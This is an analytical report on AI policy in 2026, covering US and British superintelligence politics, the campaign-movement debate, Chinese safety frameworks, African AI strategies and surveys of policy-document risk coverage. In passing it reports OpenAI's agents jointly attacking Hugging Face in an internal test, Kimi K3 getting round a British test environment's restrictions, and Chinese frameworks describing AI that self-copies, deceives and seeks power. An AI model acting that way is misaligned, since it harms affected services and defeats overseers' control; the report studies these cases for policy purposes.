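On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and, he wrote, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Force is to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology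 chief and the head of the government's personnel office. The choice of an intelligence chief fits the securitisation of AI, but the stated goal is leadership in the technology.

An early November post by Trump, quoted in the headline of the RadarOnline article, illustrates the difference between the two vocabularies. A campaigner would take "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" to mean that the president wants to build machines that might end human control. But Trump was encouraging states to welcome AI investment, which he called "GOLD", amid disputes over data centres.

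### The British call for a ban

More than 70 British members of Parliament and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a law against developing artificial superintelligence and to seek an international agreement against it, according to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post. They adopted the campaigners' demand and used "superintelligence" as the campaigners do, for a technology that does not exist yet.

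The parliamentarians who made the call are a small minority of the two Houses, and the call is not binding. It is on the lowest rung of the ladder of uptake. The American order is much higher because it has the force of a presidential instruction, but it contains nothing the campaigners wanted. Counting official documents that mention superintelligence would make the American case look like the greater success.

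The article in The Jakarta Post argues that the British debate matters even if Parliament never passes a ban, because AI safety is becoming a question of national security and governments accept greater economic costs for security. This need not lead to restraint, since Trump's administration also treats AI as a matter of national strength and concludes that the United States should go faster.

### The new Congress

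The November 2026 midterm elections changed which politicians in Washington will respond to such demands. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and favours a slowdown, counted at least 250 Democrats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash.

By Wiblin's figures, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. He thinks this is achievable, since Republicans such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led efforts to regulate AI. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. It takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. He does not expect that many to back a strong bill at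 today's level of concern.

He describes four ways around the veto. Congress could pass measures that already have wide support, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft. It could attach money for testing to bills the government cannot do without, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could question and reject nominees for AI-related posts, and committees could demand evidence from companies under oath. All four could make AI safer, but none directly slows development, except perhaps a law that forbids further training until a company has secured its models. Congress would probably have to override a veto to enact Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI.

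### Should campaigners build a mass movement?

If the obstacle is a president who says no, one response is to make refusal unpopular with voters. People who want stricter AI policy disagree about whether this would help. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written shortly before the 2025 statement, that it would do more harm than good.

Leicht argues that the right policy depends on technical facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and whether progress comes from larger training runs or from more computing power when models are used. Experts can drop a proposal when the facts change, but a movement finds this much harder because its members join for particular demands and may see a change as betrayal. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits and use the number of deaths to show that it is still serving its goal. AI campaigners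 have no such number, since nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects a movement to get stuck on outdated demands, such as a pause at the level of GPT-4 or a limit on training at 10²⁵ operations.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who want AI regulated care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies than about loss of control, and politicians could satisfy them with laws that do little for safety. Organised campaigning might even damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because the public opposition looked spontaneous. Leicht thinks politicians would have discounted that opposition if its critics could have traced it to AI safety donors. Finally, protesters can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public sees the two groups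 as separate, which is unlikely when the same donors fund both. He would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as artists concerned about copyright.

Campaigners such as Andrea Miotti, the founder of the non-profit ControlAI, favour one simple demand. In June 2026 he argued in Persuasion for an international prohibition on superintelligence, on the grounds that no known technique would keep such systems under control. He thinks governments could enforce it because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and satellites can photograph the data centres. He reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, up to a ban.

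This demand avoids part of Leicht's objection. A limit tied to GPT-4 became outdated once companies surpassed that model, but a ban on AI that can overpower human institutions stays relevant until someone builds such a system. Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a movement that succeeded with a single policy. He says that AI safety has no goal of that size, but a ban on superintelligence is one. Officials could then settle the technical details, just as the European Commission can revise the AI Act's computing threshold without consulting the public.

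But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, so the slogan might stay the same after the means of enforcing it had stopped working. Superintelligence also has no obvious boundary. Developers would say that each new model fell short of it, and officials would need tests that could show otherwise before training was complete.

Events since 2025 give each side some support. The anger that journalists describe before the midterms was largely about electricity, jobs and data centres, as Leicht would predict. But a year of public campaigning for prohibition did not stop 1,300 employees of AI companies from asking for a way to slow down. Neither outcome is strong evidence about the effect of movements, because chance events intervened. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that the laboratories were gambling with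 everyone's lives. Wiblin thinks his resignation and the attack on Hugging Face did more than anything else to win support in Congress.

The White House order showed that opponents can change what a slogan means even when its wording stays the same, a danger that neither Leicht nor Miotti discusses. As the federal government now uses the word, a ban on superintelligence would prohibit spam filters. Campaigners can explain the difference to a legislator, but a slogan is supposed to work without an explanation. They could switch to "superhuman AI", an alternative that Wiblin mentions, but they would lose some of the recognition they have built since 2025.

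Wiblin nevertheless guesses that informed groups will unite around "ban superintelligence" after the next serious accident. He expects that many of the legislators writing rules at that point will know little about AI, that the public will follow closely, and that hostility to AI companies may make interfering with them popular. Kingdon would call this period a policy window, and a message that voters can understand would help pass some law during it. Wiblin therefore wants specialists to draft good legislation in advance, including the definitions and tests that a slogan leaves out.

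## Frontier risk in Chinese and African policy

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, China Daily dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That same day, a Chinese standards committee asked in a published document whether AI might develop beyond what people can foresee and control. Chinese officials have accepted much of the worry about frontier AI but not the demand to slow down. Most African governments have said little about either and write about AI mainly as a means of economic development.

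### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note in their English version of a draft Chinese AI law that they chose between the two case by case. In their version of *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard, they use "Basic Safety Requirements" for generative AI services. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, call the same document "Basic Security Requirements". English readers may therefore see a distinction that the Chinese text does not make. Translation into Chinese could also hide a distinction made in English, such as the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, because *anquan* can translate both words.

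China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that translating *anquan* as "safety and security" also hides a disagreement. The English version of the AI *anquan* commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 uses this phrase, and some Western observers took the commitments to mean that both countries worried about the same dangers. But ten of the signatories also contributed to the national standard, which lists 31 risks and begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. The standard requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. The researcher asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and described the government's work for ethnic minorities, while the third named some programmes but promoted official ones.

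Putting one question to three chatbots is a small test, but it illustrates what a "safe" answer can mean under these rules. It does not show that *anquan* excludes the dangers Western researchers fear, because the word can cover both political censorship and biological weapons. Readers have to look at the risks listed under it.

### Where the frameworks put frontier risks

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is the best source on frontier risk in Chinese policy. Its main publisher is TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, and puts the main frontier concerns in the second group, under three headings.

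| Concern | Heading in 2024 | Other risks under the same heading |
|---|---|---|
| AI seizes control from people | Ethical risks | Discrimination; disruption of the traditional social order |
| AI helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Real-world risks | Faulty decisions in transport and finance; ordinary crime |
| AI automates cyberattacks | Cyberspace risks | False content; leaks of business secrets |

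The framework's entry on weapons refers to "dual-use items and technologies", an export control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its remedies include keeping sensitive data about weapons out of training sets and tracing who ultimately uses an AI system. The framework thus absorbs weapons risk into a concept that trade and security officials already used.

Loss of control kept more of its original content. The 2024 text describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, which is close to what Western researchers describe, but it lists this risk last among the ethical risks. The framework also uses "loss of control" for system failures that endanger users, such as in a self-driving car, so searches for the phrase also turn up ordinary accidents. It counts foreign export restrictions as a safety risk because they could interrupt the supply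 of chips.

The September 2025 revision gave loss of control more prominence. According to The Straits Times, TC260 added a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before an AI system seeks power. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that an appendix calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control". The revision also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, meaning that dangerous knowledge spreads to terrorists, not that a machine disobeys.

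The revision added a third class of risks, called derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and energy demand. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, places ethical concerns in this class, so the scenario of AI escaping control probably moved there too. Chinese commentators described the revision in stronger terms than its headings. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said that the revision protected national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang's statement thus combines Bostrom's concern with human survival and the Communist Party's long-standing concern with stability.

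TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle and the three classes and adds a separate appendix on AI agents. The preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance about whether people can still foresee and control its direction. The American employees' letter of July 2026 raised the same concern about automated AI development. But the Chinese framework describes innovation in AI as the top priority. A notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), sums up the approach as classifying risks, responding with technical measures and governing comprehensively. This approach assumes that institutions can manage the danger while development continues.

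President Xi Jinping has also used this vocabulary. In July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control" and called for attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, two of the framework's three classes. He may have taken these terms from the framework, or his remarks and the framework may both reflect earlier discussions among officials.

### From guidance to rules

The frameworks are guidance, and frontier concepts have been harder to get into China's stricter texts. In a February 2024 document on generative AI, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Officials then began to turn the document into a national standard, but the first draft did not mention long-term risks. The standard issued in 2025 covers political content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

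This may be changing for AI agents. The Standard reports that in May 2026 three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. Developers have to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. The word "operational" brings the concept closer to faults that engineers can test for, and leaves aside whether a machine might one day compete with humanity for power.

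Officials had already handled a small case in this practical way. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's files and accounts. The national computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Zhang and colleagues treat this warning as a limited example of an AI system departing from its user's intentions. They report that regulators restricted OpenClaw's use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. The regulators already had powers in that area.

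### A proposal to use the emergency system

In an academic paper first circulated in 2025, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to bring catastrophic risk into China's binding requirements. Their proposal starts from the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, and TC260's guidance on generative AI emergencies already follows these phases.

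| Phase | Existing duties or guidance | Main additions proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Registration before public release; records of training data; an emergency plan | A frontier safety policy; sharing of information about threats |
| Monitoring and early warning | Assessment against the 31 risks; monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; checks by data centres for AI that copies itself |
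| Response and rescue | Procedures for ten kinds of incident at four levels of severity | Suspension of access to a dangerous model, including inside the company |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Review of the response | Investigations that do not seek to blame staff; practice exercises |

The proposal centers on the first two phases. At present, a Chinese provider has to submit records and pass a security assessment before it can offer a generative AI service to the public. The proposal would add a frontier safety policy, similar to a Western company's safety framework, to the records and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The policy would set several capability thresholds above the model's current level and a planned safeguard for each. If a later version came close to helping an amateur make a pathogen, the developer would already have decided how to safeguard the model. The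 regulator could withhold registration from a developer that had no policy or failed the tests.

Under this proposal, officials would add a document and some tests to a procedure they already run, which fits the argument that new concerns do best inside existing institutions. Emergency officials are also used to preparing for disasters that may never happen. The paper defines a catastrophe in familiar terms, as dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, citing China's plan for natural disasters and California's SB 53 in support of this scale.

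Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tests can miss dangers nobody anticipated and that companies may under-report what they find. Registration also comes late in a model's development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese company might run a similar test long before it had a public service to register. A rule tied to registration might not cover that test, although the proposal includes repeated testing throughout development.

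A legal duty would still add something to companies' promises. Three Chinese companies signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, but none had published a safety framework by the time of the paper. A survey the paper cites found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers published results of their risk evaluations. In July 2025 Chinese companies revised their own commitments, and Wang (2025) reports in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* that the new text added the prevention of frontier AI risks.

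### American and Chinese statements since 2024

These texts are more recent than the main early comparison of the US and China, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. For that paper, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders, searching in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" and following a similar procedure in English. Experts in both countries had spoken about intelligence explosions and AI that escapes control. Fang Binxing, a Chinese computer scientist, had written in 2020 that AI systems defending their own survival could bring disaster. Chinese texts also expressed concern about content that challenged the Communist Party, a subject absent from the American ones.

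Wasil and Durgin say that their search was not systematic. They looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so they could not show how common such views were or whether they affected policy. But Fang's remark bears on the question of influence because it predates ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statement. Some Chinese scientists were taking part in the debate before any government had adopted its vocabulary.

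Much of the comparison is now out of date. It noted that China had announced no AI safety institute, but China now has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of work by well-placed people, including former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao and government adviser Xue Lan. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China. Wasil and Durgin found that loss of control was mentioned mostly by scientists, but it now appears in statements by Xi and the foreign ministry.

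Scientists have meanwhile kept working together. In April 2026, Bengio, Yao and others met in London and warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that they asked governments to cooperate against such attacks and the misuse of biology. A month earlier, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had discussed frontier AI under terrorism, transnational crime and international security. Rival governments may find it easier to cooperate against terrorists than to agree on the pace of their own AI development. The two governments have since agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI.

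Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told reporters in September that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as wanting safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". The ministry also said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, and wanted the United Nations to take the main role.

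### What African governments say about AI

African governments' priorities are harder to reconstruct because relatively few have published strategies. For their July 2026 essay *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read national strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. They judged the collection too small and varied for automated text analysis.

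They coded each strategy for its tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the detail of its institutional plans. For safety, they distinguished proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, from structural ones, such as concentrated power, weakened democracy and AI systems with misaligned goals. They also sorted the speeches by posture into "Development Champions", "Governance Advocates" and "Strategic Balancers".

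| Attention to safety | National strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | South Africa, Kenya, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania | Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda |

All fourteen strategies put high emphasis on development, as did every set of speeches except Morocco's, which was rated medium. Nigeria links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to become a hub for the continent. Where the texts discuss safety, they focus on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of structural risks.

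Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its speeches scored low. Iluobe and Selvan point out that strategies often contain aspirations a government cannot yet carry out. The difference in scores therefore does not show which text better reflects policy. The ratings also depend on the coders' judgement, and the essay does not report how closely they agreed.

The line between proximate and structural risks is also unclear. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of platforms and data colonialism, in which foreign companies extract value from local data. The essay counts these among near-term concerns, although two of its main structural risks are concentrated power and technological dependency. Kenya's strategy may therefore describe part of the structural problem in its own terms. The risk that AI could help someone make biological weapons, a central concern in China and California,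 does not fit easily into either group.

### Two explanations for the silence

African governments may not have encountered frontier concepts, or may have found them unconvincing. They have had few chances to shape the discussion, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. But lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenya and Nigeria signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which included a warning of catastrophic harm. Their later AI strategies gave safety considerable attention but dealt mostly with more immediate dangers. These dangers have visible victims, and regulators have some tools to address them. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions.

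Governments may also have understood the concepts and ranked other problems higher. The Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI", which suggests that he had heard the warnings but was more worried about missing out on the technology. A country without reliable electricity has good reasons to pay for power stations before it pays for tests of frontier models. It also has little influence over how a Californian company trains those models, so its officials may achieve more by working on other problems.

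Iluobe and Selvan think this defence is incomplete because disinformation and job losses are already present, dependence on foreign technology is growing now, and technology companies influence what governments see as urgent. This is a good argument for attention to AI's harms in general, but a weaker one for attention to misaligned systems, because a danger can be urgent for humanity even if an African ministry can do little about it. Their stronger argument is that contracts, infrastructure and international standards are hard to change later, so governments that wait may have to accept rules that others designed. They also cite research that found that safety tests made elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, partly because of differences in language and infrastructure.

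### How well localisation explains each case

Acharya's theory of localisation fits China well. Respected insiders took up ideas from an international debate and officials placed them under familiar headings, which let China offer the world its own model of governance. According to China Daily, Hong said the 2025 revision aligned with international norms while also offering "a China solution". The concept of control also suited its audience because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. A slowdown, by contrast, conflicts with the priority given to development, and when American companies propose one, Chinese state media see an attempt to hold China back.

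But Chinese scientists helped to develop these ideas, so calling the process localisation exaggerates how foreign they were. China's position as a developer also explains much of its policy. It has companies whose models might escape control, and regulators with authority over those companies. In August 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a British test environment. Chinese officials would have had reason to write rules for such models even without an imported concept.

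Localisation explains the near-term content of African policies better than it explains their omission of structural risks. Kenya's concern with data colonialism looks like a local version of a wider worry about corporate power. Dependence on foreign developers probably explains more of why these policies do not discuss loss of control, since African regulators usually encounter a frontier model only as a finished product. Limited state capacity also matters, but it cannot explain all the differences, since Rwanda is much poorer than Egypt and its strategy pays more attention to safety. States could offset some of their individual weakness by acting jointly. For example, the African Union could ask foreign developers for their test results on behalf of its 55 members, most of which would have little chance of getting them alone.

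## What surveys of policy documents show

If a new concern enters policy more easily when an existing institution can deal with it, policy documents should often mention hacked AI systems and leaked personal data, because governments already have cybersecurity agencies and privacy regulators. They should rarely mention the welfare of AI systems, because no agency is responsible for machines that might be conscious. Researchers' counts across many documents partly match this prediction, but several cases don't fit well and suggest that other explanations matter too.

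### AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018

*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, analyses 49 documents from the first wave of AI policy. Governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups in the European Union and the United States published them between 2016 and 2018. The study leaves out ethics guidelines and texts about a single sector such as health, so the collection gives a fair idea of what people then thought AI policy in general was about.

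Concentration of power was an important concern in the policy documents. In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, complained that the "big five" technology companies controlled the vast majority of AI development. The usual remedy was a more active state and wide public consultation, but Ulnicane and colleagues note that the documents were vague about how to stop powerful interests from capturing it.

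Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, re-examined the same documents to identify their stated purposes for developing AI. Many of these purposes came from older technology policy. Since the 1950s and 1960s, governments have promoted new technologies as a source of growth and a way to keep up with rivals. The AI documents repeated this reasoning, along with the usual proposals for research funding and skilled workers. In 2018 the European Commission warned that European industry "cannot miss the train". The documents also presented AI as a way to help with problems such as climate change and disease, but did not consider whether this aim might conflict with growth.

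The collection consists of strategies, reports and papers, and some of its strongest warnings about power came from think tanks and researchers outside government. It is good evidence that people in policy circles were discussing a concern, but weak evidence that governments meant to act on it.

### The MIT and CSET mapping

The largest survey uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies maintained by CSET. The archive held several hundred texts when it opened in July 2024, according to *Introducing AGORA*. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and CSET classify its documents by 24 kinds of AI risk, the same list that Coggins and colleagues applied to OpenAI's framework. They had classified more than 1,000 documents by April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

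A language model classifies the documents. In a pilot described by CSET, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on more than 950 documents. For the April update they replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one, according to a summary by the blogger learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. A document now scores 1 if it does not mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

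*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for 684 US federal documents in the archive whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table includes the five most and five least covered risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
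|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics (an unsafe race) | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 10 |
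| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Almost half of the documents mention security flaws, and about 3 per cent mention concentration of power, which had been a prominent worry in the 2016–2018 collection. Nine documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact and may collude or trigger each other's failures.

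The bottom of the ranking is probably reliable, because AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort were the three least covered risks in the pilot, the larger archive and the federal subset, even though the researchers changed the scale in between.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The order at the top is less reliable. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the results, warned that the model did not identify "governance failure" reliably enough for the category's high ranking to be usable. The category is meant for texts that discuss how oversight might fail, but the model tended to include texts that simply describe oversight. The researchers' instructions now exclude such texts, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative still reports that the model finds too much coverage in texts with governance language, so the figure of 267 is probably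 too high.

The "Competitive dynamics" category may have a similar problem. It covers the danger that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, but many American documents mention competition with China as a reason to develop AI faster, and a model could easily mistake one for the other. Only 41 of the 251 documents describe measures in any detail.

Six documents were also too few to test the model on rare risks. If 9 in 684 documents mention multi-agent risks, a random sample of six has about a 92 per cent chance of including none of them. The pilot could show whether the model's results matched people's on common subjects, but it probably revealed little about how well the model recognises uncommon ones. A fuller validation study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still under way in 2026.

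The archive is also an uneven sample of the world's policy, since most of its texts are in English and come from the US federal government. Many never became law. By the blogger's account of the April update, 44 per cent of the texts written as binding law were in force, 43 per cent were defunct and 12 per cent were still proposals. The counts therefore reflect what American officials and legislators wrote about more than what the law requires. A major executive order and a short section of a bill on flood forecasting each count as one text.

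### Franklin's scores for 21 instruments

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) used a smaller sample and a stricter test, scoring 21 laws, declarations, standards and company policies against 29 risks. A document scored 0 on a risk it did not mention, 1 if the risk appeared only in a preamble or statement of principle, 2 if there were specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties or an oversight body backed them up. Franklin did the scoring alone and published it in a forum post, but the excerpts and reasoning are online for others to challenge.

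The average score was 0.64 out of 3. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58 per cent of the resulting cells scored 0, 30 per cent scored 1, 10 per cent scored 2 and 2 per cent scored 3. Almost all the top scores went to the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

| Category | Average of all 21 | Anthropic's policy | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
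| Governance and institutional | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict, well below the two companies' scores. The comparison makes the companies look better than they are, because the rubric gives 2 points for a detailed voluntary practice even though a company can abandon it. OpenAI's framework scored 2.0 on security and conflict, although Coggins and colleagues had concluded that it does not guarantee any mitigation.

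Franklin argues that companies cover the risks that overlap with their commercial interests and ignore those they contribute to, such as market concentration and regulatory capture. The scores support this for economic risks. They are less clear for the governance category, which includes the concentration of AI laboratories and regulatory capture. Anthropic scored 1.3 there, above the average for all 21 instruments, but that score is itself an average, so it does not show whether Anthropic's policy addresses the company's own power or scored well on other subjects in the category.

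### Scoring a mention and a duty

The EU AI Act's treatment of loss of control shows how much can depend on a single cell. Applying Franklin's rubric step by step gives three possible answers, none of which comes from Franklin's own matrix:

- The recitals mention control problems, but the definition of systemic risk does not. A scorer who looks for the words would give 1.
- The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is an operative provision. A scorer who accepts that loss of control is one of those risks would give at least 2.
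- Fines back up that duty, so the same scorer could go up to 3.

Franklin's rule is to score what a text mandates and ignore what it implies, which favours the lowest score. A lawyer who had read the Code of Practice, which names loss of control, would probably prefer the highest. The 29 risks are divided into eight categories, so each category has three or four on average. Changing one risk's score from 1 to 3 raises the category's score by half a point or more, and the Act scores only one point below Anthropic on alignment and control.

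The MIT scale scores the same passages differently. It would count the recital as a brief mention and a duty with clear procedures as detailed coverage. Adding a fine would not change the score, so a voluntary standard and an enforceable law can score the same.

### Why the surveys disagree about alignment

Alignment and control is Franklin's best-covered category, but the most similar single risk, AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, appears in fewer than 6 per cent of the federal documents.

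Most of the difference probably comes from how each survey chose its documents. AGORA includes any law or policy that directly and substantively addresses AI. Its federal texts include a weather service research fellowship that may involve machine learning and a training programme for officials who buy technology for the government, and there is little reason for either to discuss misaligned goals. Franklin chose instruments for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI, and included policies that companies wrote specifically about dangerous models. If, for example, ten texts in an archive of 1,000 discussed misalignment, coverage would be 1 per cent in the full archive but almost half in a sample of 21 that included all ten.

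The categories also differ. Franklin's category includes things AI laboratories already do, such as safety evaluations, which the MIT list would spread over several risks, including robustness and dangerous capabilities. The federal count is a better guide to how often American officials think about misalignment, while Franklin's scores are more useful for studying the texts that specialists in frontier AI usually discuss.

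### Do risks that fit existing institutions do better?

Franklin concludes that governance "follows institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude". The MIT AI Risk Initiative is more cautious, saying coverage may reflect how directly a risk maps to established regulatory concepts, how mature the topic is, or whether legal and technical frameworks for it exist. Hung and colleagues also think established categories help.

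The counts for security and privacy support this claim, as do those for multi-agent risks and AI welfare. But concentration of power, worse jobs and environmental harm each appear in fewer than 40 of the 684 documents, even though all three have an obvious institutional home. The United States has had antitrust law since 1890, a labour department since 1913 and an Environmental Protection Agency since 1970.

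One possible defense of the claim is that these institutions already have the powers they need, so no new texts about AI are necessary. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, and its counts would not include an antitrust case brought against an AI company under older statutes. Finance fits this explanation, since experts consider this heavily regulated sector extremely vulnerable to most AI risks, but only 93 of the federal documents mention it. But good institutional fit would then explain both a large number of documents and a small one, which is as circular as explaining a campaign's success by its resonance. Counting general laws and court cases as well would help address this problem.

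The evidence on detail also gives the claim little support. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks with an established regulatory category are likely to receive operational detail, particularly in the public sector. But in their data, 22 per cent of the documents that mention security flaws cover them in detail, and the share for privacy is 26 per cent. The share for misaligned goals, which have no established regulator, is also 26 per cent, though this rests on only ten documents. Fit with existing institutions may help a risk get mentioned without leading to operational detail.

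A government's direct authority over a sector may matter more than how well a policy frame fits existing concepts. About two-thirds of the documents that mention public administration or national security describe measures for those sectors in detail. For every other sector, the share is below half. A president can order federal departments to test the AI systems they buy, whereas rules for banks or hospitals usually involve a regulator, consultation and possibly a lawsuit.

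#### Age

New topics take time to reach legislation, and some of the federal texts took up to 664 days from proposal to enactment. The low count for multi-agent risks may plausibly reflect how new the topic is, especially since the federal collection ends six months before OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. If events drive uptake, as Kingdon's theory predicts, the next edition should include more than nine documents on these risks. But newness can't explain the low counts for concentration of power, which was already prominent in 2016–2018, or misaligned machines, which Wiener warned about in 1960.

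#### Severity

Officials might write more about some risks because those risks are more dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the same 24 risks. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and could read each other's reasons and change their ratings. Assuming no new safeguards, they expected the most severe harm over five years from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

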